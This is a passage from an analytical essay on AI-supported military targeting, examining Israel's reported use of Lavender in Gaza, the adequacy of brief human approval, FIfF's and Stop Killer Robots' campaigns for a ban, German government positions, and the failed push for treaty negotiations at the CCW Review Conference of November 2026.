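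The statement also gives no figure for how often officers make mistakes when they compile such lists by hand. Even if their error rate is higher, the software could still do more harm by producing a longer list. If analysts got 20 per cent of a 1,000-name list wrong, 200 people would be on it by mistake, far fewer than 3,700.

The soldiers told +972 that in the first weeks of the war, the army accepted 5 to 20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking target and more than 100 for a senior commander. These figures are limits for a single strike, not averages. Five civilian deaths for each of the 37,000 people on the list would make 185,000, but the civil society groups that issued a statement on AI warfare in June 2026 put the total number of Palestinians killed in Gaza at 72,000 or more. The army therefore cannot have attacked everyone on the list and killed that many civilians each time.

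The limits on civilian deaths still matter more than the software's errors. In ten strikes on low-ranking targets, Lavender would on average have picked the wrong person once, while the rules would have allowed 50 to 200 other civilians to die. A program without errors would have spared only the misidentified person. People set those limits and decided to bomb homes. The statement's long passages on technical mistakes therefore miss the larger part of the problem, though it also condemns the tolerated deaths.

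The groups concluded that Lavender works no differently from a big, imprecise bomb. A commander who drops such a bomb on a crowded street is responsible for its known effects. Likewise, a commander who uses Lavender and accepts that one in ten of the targets it marks is wrong can't call the resulting deaths unforeseeable. Prosecutors would still have to prove more, because knowing the error rate is not the same as knowing that a particular target is a civilian.

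### Twenty seconds

Defenders of human approval can reply that the 20 seconds show a fault in one army's procedure, not in the software. Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, took this view of a mistaken strike on an elementary school in Iran in 2026, which killed at least 175 people, mostly schoolgirls. It argued that the problem was the US Defense Department's deeply flawed process for selecting targets, regardless of whether AI had been involved. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) examines how attackers who use a program like Lavender can meet their existing duty to verify targets at each stage.

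Software might leave more room for care. It could make the vetting of targets faster and more accurate, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. Slow approval also has drawbacks. David Deptula, a retired American general, told the magazine that early in the Afghan war a four-star general had to approve every bomb, and that such restrictive rules once made the United States miss a chance to kill the Taliban leader Mullah Omar.

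Arithmetic supports the defenders. At 20 seconds each, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour each, a hundred officers would need about nine weeks. Israel's army had the resources to do that, so it chose to rush the approvals, and a rule could forbid such haste.

FIfF's side replies, with good reason, that armies want this software largely because it is fast. The head of GhostPlay, a Bundeswehr research project, hopes that quick data processing will give soldiers more time for "ethical and informed decisions". In Gaza, if +972's sources are right, the army spent the time it saved on attacking more targets. This is only one case, but any other army would face strong pressure to do the same.

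More time would help only if the officer had something to check the mark against. Listening for a male voice will catch a woman whom the program has mistaken for a militant, but not a neighbour, a policeman or a man who shares a militant's name, and these are the mistakes Lavender reportedly makes. The officer would need evidence from another source and a real chance to refuse. The number of marks that officers rejected would help show whether their approval made a difference. It added little if they rejected almost none, but they may have been catching the program's mistakes if they rejected about one in ten.

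One soldier told +972 that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which resembles Arkin's argument. "The machine did it coldly," he said. "And that made it easier." That ease is a risk, because someone who is reluctant to kill may hesitate for good reason.

### What a ban would reach

Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, since even a careless approval is a human intervention. Stop Killer Robots agrees, and in *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza* it called Lavender a data processing system and stressed that a human separately decides on each strike. But the coalition also saw the loss of meaningful human control that it fears from autonomous weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons could therefore fail to cover Lavender, unless states also defined how much control a human must have.

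FIfF and its partners avoided this gap by asking that international law treat targeted killing supported by systems like Lavender as a war crime, rather than asking for a weapons ban. Deliberate attacks on civilians are already war crimes, and so are attacks that the attacker knows will cause clearly excessive civilian deaths. The proposal would add cases in which the target is a fighter and no bystander dies, if such software helped to find him. An officer who used a paper file to find the same man would not commit this new crime. The three groups do not explain this difference or define which programs are "like Lavender".

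Rehak put the demand more broadly in an interview with the news site netzpolitik.org on 13 May 2024. The headline quotes him as saying that the use of such AI systems must count as a war crime, and does not mention targeted killing. By 2026 he was placing more weight on the people in charge, arguing in the talk to the data protection association that debates about whether humans or machines decide distract from the responsibility of politicians, military leaders and the companies involved. He considered the army's configuration of the system, including its movable threshold, a mass violation of the law of war.

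This fits the figures better than the complaint about faulty software does. The reported numbers show that the army accepted a great many civilian deaths, which is a grave charge in itself, but they don't prove Rehak's further claim that the actual goal of such systems is to harm civilians.

The German government avoided these questions in its January 2026 answer to an inquiry by the Left Party, which the Bundestag published as *Einsatz von KI-gestützten Zielsystemen im militärischen Kontext und völkerrechtliche Implikationen* (2026). The government knew that Israel uses AI-supported systems to record and pre-screen possible targets, alongside manual analysis, but said it had no further details. It held that existing international law applies and that human control is of central importance. When asked for minimum requirements for such systems, it gave none of its own, and it did not say whether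 accepting up to 100 civilian deaths in an attack is unlawful. Its answer also leaves open whether 20 seconds is enough to count as human control.

American forces used the Maven Smart System, a targeting program, to help identify targets in the war against Iran in early 2026, according to Arms Control Today (2026). On 15 June 2026 a coalition of civil society groups responded with Access Now's *Joint statement on AI in warfare*. FIfF and Stop Killer Robots are among the 137 organisations that signed it, and Rehak and Heck also signed as individuals. The Working Group and IMI, FIfF's partners in the Lavender statement, are not among the signatories.

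The signatories cite reports that the United States and Israel struck nearly 2,000 targets in Iran within 48 hours, or about one every minute and a half. That rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because many teams work at once and may have prepared their lists long before. The signatories reject the idea that a "human in the loop" can at present prevent the harm. They want companies to stop supplying targeting software and states to stop using AI tools in military targeting.

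This statement would cover Lavender whether or not Lavender counts as an autonomous weapon, and unlike the 2024 statement, it does not ask states to create a new war crime. Taken literally, it would also rule out a program that only warns an officer that the building he is about to bomb is a school.

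## A binding ban or something weaker? FIfF, Stop Killer Robots and the Geneva talks

There is no evidence that FIfF is a member of the Stop Killer Robots coalition, though both want a treaty.

### FIfF's relation to the coalition

According to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026), FIfF listed eight memberships in the German parliament's public lobbying register in June 2026. They include the European digital rights network EDRi, the peace network Kooperation für den Frieden and the conference of computer science student councils, but not Stop Killer Robots. The long list of partners in FIfF's 2021 brochure also omits the coalition, though it includes the Working Group Against Armed Drones.

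In March 2019 the coalition's German partners wrote to the foreign minister, Heiko Maas, and FIfF did not sign the letter. Later that month the coalition held a global meeting in Berlin. The list of participants in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on Activities* (2020) does not include FIfF.

This evidence falls just short of proof. An older member list from Stop Killer Robots has only three entries for Germany and omits Facing Finance, whose director was the campaign's German spokesman, so a missing name there means little. The letter is also weak evidence, because the peace society DFG-VK signed it before joining the coalition. The register is stronger evidence, since FIfF supplied the entry itself and included even minor memberships. It seems fair to call FIfF an ally that shares the coalition's main demand.

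FIfF and Stop Killer Robots also have people and partners in common. Noel Sharkey and Jürgen Altmann, who both wrote for FIfF's journal in 2009, co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC). ICRAC is one of nine organisations on the coalition's steering committee. Another is Amnesty International, which FIfF counts among its partners.

FIfF seems to have pressed the German government from within Germany. It mentions no work at the Geneva talks in its brochure or register entry, though a member may have attended without FIfF recording it there. It could hardly afford to attend regularly, since in 2025 it spent at most 10,000 euros on lobbying and assigned a tenth of one full-time post to it. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2025*, the coalition sponsored 19 campaigners for a single UN meeting in New York that May.

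### Who campaigns in Germany

Facing Finance, a Berlin association that researches the investments of banks and funds, has led the German campaign. Its director, Thomas Küchenmeister, was the spokesman, and Human Rights Watch coordinated the international campaign at the time. Facing Finance still lists the campaign's German website as one of its own in its entry in the Bundestag's register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026).

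The letter that Facing Finance (2019) sent to Maas on 10 March had twelve signatories. They included Facing Finance, Human Rights Watch, DFG-VK, the women's peace league WILPF, Greenpeace, Oxfam and the church aid agencies Brot für die Welt and Misereor. Altmann signed for ICRAC. The signatories asked Maas to call for a binding ban in Geneva and wanted Germany to adopt its own moratorium until a treaty existed.

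The campaigners spent only a few lines on the technical argument that a robot could hardly apply the law of war. Kreowski had made that argument at length in Berlin three months earlier, so FIfF could have helped with it. But the campaigners turned to the German Informatics Society, which has 20,000 members and had urged the government in February to do more for a ban. A foreign minister was probably more likely to listen to a large professional body than to a small peace group.

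Even the Federation of German Industries, whose members include the arms maker Rheinmetall, called for a binding ban. That position may have required little sacrifice. In May 2019 Rheinmetall's chief executive told shareholders that the company did not develop, make or sell autonomous or even semi-autonomous systems. By his account, a ban would not have affected its business.

### What Germany promised

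Germany's governing parties had promised an Ächtung of autonomous weapons in their coalition agreements of 2013 and 2018. In September 2018, Maas asked the United Nations to support his initiative "before it is too late". But in Geneva, Germany and France proposed a non-binding political declaration, which the twelve signatories called a significant contradiction of the coalition agreement.

The 2018 agreement contains the sentence "Wir wollen sie weltweit ächten", which Kreowski quoted in FIfF-Kommunikation (2020). The coalition translated this as "We want to ban them globally" and concluded that Germany had committed itself to a treaty. But *ächten* can also mean to condemn, which governments can do in a declaration, so the sentence did not necessarily promise a treaty. The signatories of the letter quoted a stronger phrase, an *Ächtung* "under international law", which appears to come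 from the 2013 agreement. They had a good case under that older promise but a weaker one under the promise then in force.

Maas did not resolve the ambiguity. At an arms control conference he hosted on 15 March 2019, he said that autonomous weapons needed new rules but did not propose negotiations on a treaty. The day before, Human Rights Watch (2019) had urged Germany to start such negotiations. Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her campaign against landmines, was blunter, telling reporters "You cannot lead from the rear" when she came to Berlin a week later.

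### Why settle for a declaration?

By the coalition's own account, German diplomats proposed measures weaker than a ban in order to broker an agreement among the major powers. The CCW decides by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty there, and the United States, Russia and China opposed a ban. A treaty without those powers would mostly bind states that had no plans to build such weapons. A declaration might at least commit the major powers to some form of human control, and later negotiators could build on it.

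This approach led the CCW states, including the United States and Russia, to adopt eleven non-binding principles in November 2019. One is that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. But the states did not settle what a responsible human has to do, so an army whose officers approve each target in 20 seconds could claim to comply.

The twelve signatories doubted that a declaration would get the United States, Russia or Israel to join an Ächtung (outlawing) of autonomous weapons. They have been right so far, since all three were still resisting binding rules in November 2026.

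### Is existing law enough?

Some opponents of a treaty think the world needs no new instrument of any kind. The law of war already applies to every weapon, and states that have joined the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether using a new weapon would be unlawful before they introduce it. A weapon that cannot tell a taxi from an army truck should fail this check, while one that can might pass. A ban would forbid both, even if the second spared more civilians than human soldiers do. States would also have to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons before they could ban them.

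The 2019 letter made this argument easier for its opponents by saying that the Red Cross regards weapons without human control as a violation of the law of war. If these weapons are already illegal, opponents can fairly ask what a ban would add.

A binding ban could add clarity. Indiscriminate attacks were illegal long before the 1997 landmine treaty, but armies kept laying mines because each thought its own minefields lawful. The treaty replaced those judgements with a plain rule. Weapon reviews have the same weakness, because each government checks its own weapons and usually keeps the results secret. The Red Cross has recommended new binding rules since 2021.

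Catching a state that breaks such a treaty would be hard. The Oxford researchers' appeal, reprinted in FIfF-Kommunikation, mentions a UN report that a drone had probably carried out a fully autonomous attack in Libya, but the UN could not confirm it. If investigators cannot establish afterwards whether a person gave the order, a government can say that one did. States can also leave a treaty when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to withdraw from the landmine treaty because of Russia.

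These are serious objections to relying on a treaty alone, but they apply at least as strongly to a declaration, which a government can ignore without breaking any law. A treaty would also give companies, courts and parliaments in member states a rule to apply at home. The argument for a treaty is therefore better than the one for a declaration, provided that enough states with modern armies join.

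### A ban, or a ban with rules

FIfF and the coalition no longer want quite the same treaty. In 2019 the coalition spoke only of prohibiting killer robots, but by 2025 its goal was a treaty "to prohibit and regulate" autonomous weapons. It wants to ban systems that target people and require meaningful human control over any use of force.

Both policies would outlaw a drone that searches for people and attacks them without further orders. The coalition's treaty could permit a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, as long as the crew supervised it and the rules limited where and when it fired. FIfF's ban would probably cover the gun, because FIfF also wants to outlaw semi-autonomous precursors. It would certainly cover a remotely piloted Reaper, which the coalition's treaty would not cover.

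FIfF wants regulation in addition to the ban. The first demand in its 2024 memorandum is for comprehensive control and regulation of all weapons based on information technology, through agreements that aim at far-reaching disarmament.

The coalition's version has a practical advantage because many states rely on automatic missile defences and would never sign a treaty that took them away. It would also lead to a long argument over which weapons to permit, and any government will be tempted to claim that its own qualify. FIfF's ban is easier to explain, but few governments would accept it.

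The coalition has moved closer to FIfF on software that selects targets. In 2025 the coalition extended its work from autonomous weapons to targeting and decision-support systems. Its director, Nicole van Rooijen, described a "pipeline of harm" that begins when somebody collects a person's data without consent and can end with an attack on that person. FIfF made a similar connection in its Cyberpeace campaign, when it argued that drone attacks depend on location data from phones. FIfF works on both data protection and weapons, so it could probably contribute more here than on treaty law.

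### Counting the states

Campaigners cite the number of states on their side, but the figures measure different things. The first figure in the table comes from Kreowski's Berlin talk, the second from the letter to Maas and the third from Kreowski's 2020 article. The next three are from the coalition's annual report for 2025, and the last is from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

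| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | 26 | a ban |
| March 2019 | 28 | a preventive ban |
| Late 2020 | 30 | a ban |
| September 2025 | 42 | moving towards negotiations on the basis of the chair's draft |
| November 2025 | 46 | the same |
| December 2025 | 164 | a UN General Assembly resolution urging further work "with a view to future negotiations" |
| November 2026 | 98 | a legally binding instrument |

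Support for a ban grew by only four states in two years. A binding instrument may prohibit some weapons and only set rules for others, so the 98 states that support one are not evidence that support for a ban has since tripled. Even a state that would never give up its missile defences can be among them. The states that cast the 164 votes committed themselves to even less.

Germany supported none of the early calls for a ban, but in September 2025 it and France joined the group of 42 that said it was "ready to move ahead towards negotiations". This was a real change for two governments that had once proposed a declaration, though the group spoke only of "an instrument", which could be either a declaration or a treaty.

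States first met to discuss autonomous weapons under the CCW in May 2014, and a ban was only one of the proposals. Kreowski was therefore wrong to write in 2020 that they had been discussing a ban there for ten years. At the first meeting, the coalition and a small group of states called for a ban. No state openly argued for using autonomous weapons offensively, which may have made agreement look closer than it was.

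### The Review Conference of November 2026

For several years a group of government experts worked in Geneva on a "rolling text", a draft of elements for a possible instrument. The chair revised the draft after each round. The coalition found it too weak. In March 2025 it complained that the draft lacked both a prohibition on systems that target people and ethical and human rights considerations.

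The experts adopted their final text at their last session, which ended in early September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the text did not fully reflect the progress that states had made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Campaigners accepted an imperfect draft because they expected to improve it once negotiations began, which required a mandate from the member states.

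The chance came at the CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. At these conferences, members review the convention and decide on further work. Travers (2026) writes in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* that states were to discuss what could become the basis of a future instrument. Human Rights Watch warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) that failing to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. The coalition counted its 98 supporters halfway through the week. If all of them belong to the convention, they make up about three quarters of its 128 members.

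That was not enough under the consensus rule. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reported that the conference could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding law. The states will continue talking until 2028 and have left open whether any future measures will be legally binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, wrote that Russia blocked formal negotiations. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) blames the United States, Russia and Israel. The two accounts are compatible, since one objection is enough to stop a mandate and other opponents then need not object openly.

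The outcome weakens the case for keeping the military powers in the talks whatever that requires. Twelve years of meetings have brought them no closer to binding rules, while armies have kept developing the weapons. Supporters of the CCW can answer that the powers are at least still taking part, and that the experts' text is more concrete than anything states had in 2014.

States that want a treaty could also negotiate one through the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations and Russia could not veto them. In 2017 a majority of states used this route to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined it, and neither has Germany, which relies on American nuclear protection.

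If something similar happened with autonomous weapons, Germany would have to decide whether it wanted a treaty even without the United States and Russia. In 2020, Kreowski demanded that the government finally put its promised Ächtung into practice. A government could claim to have done that by signing a declaration, but it would find it harder to avoid a demand to join treaty negotiations whether or not the major powers take part.
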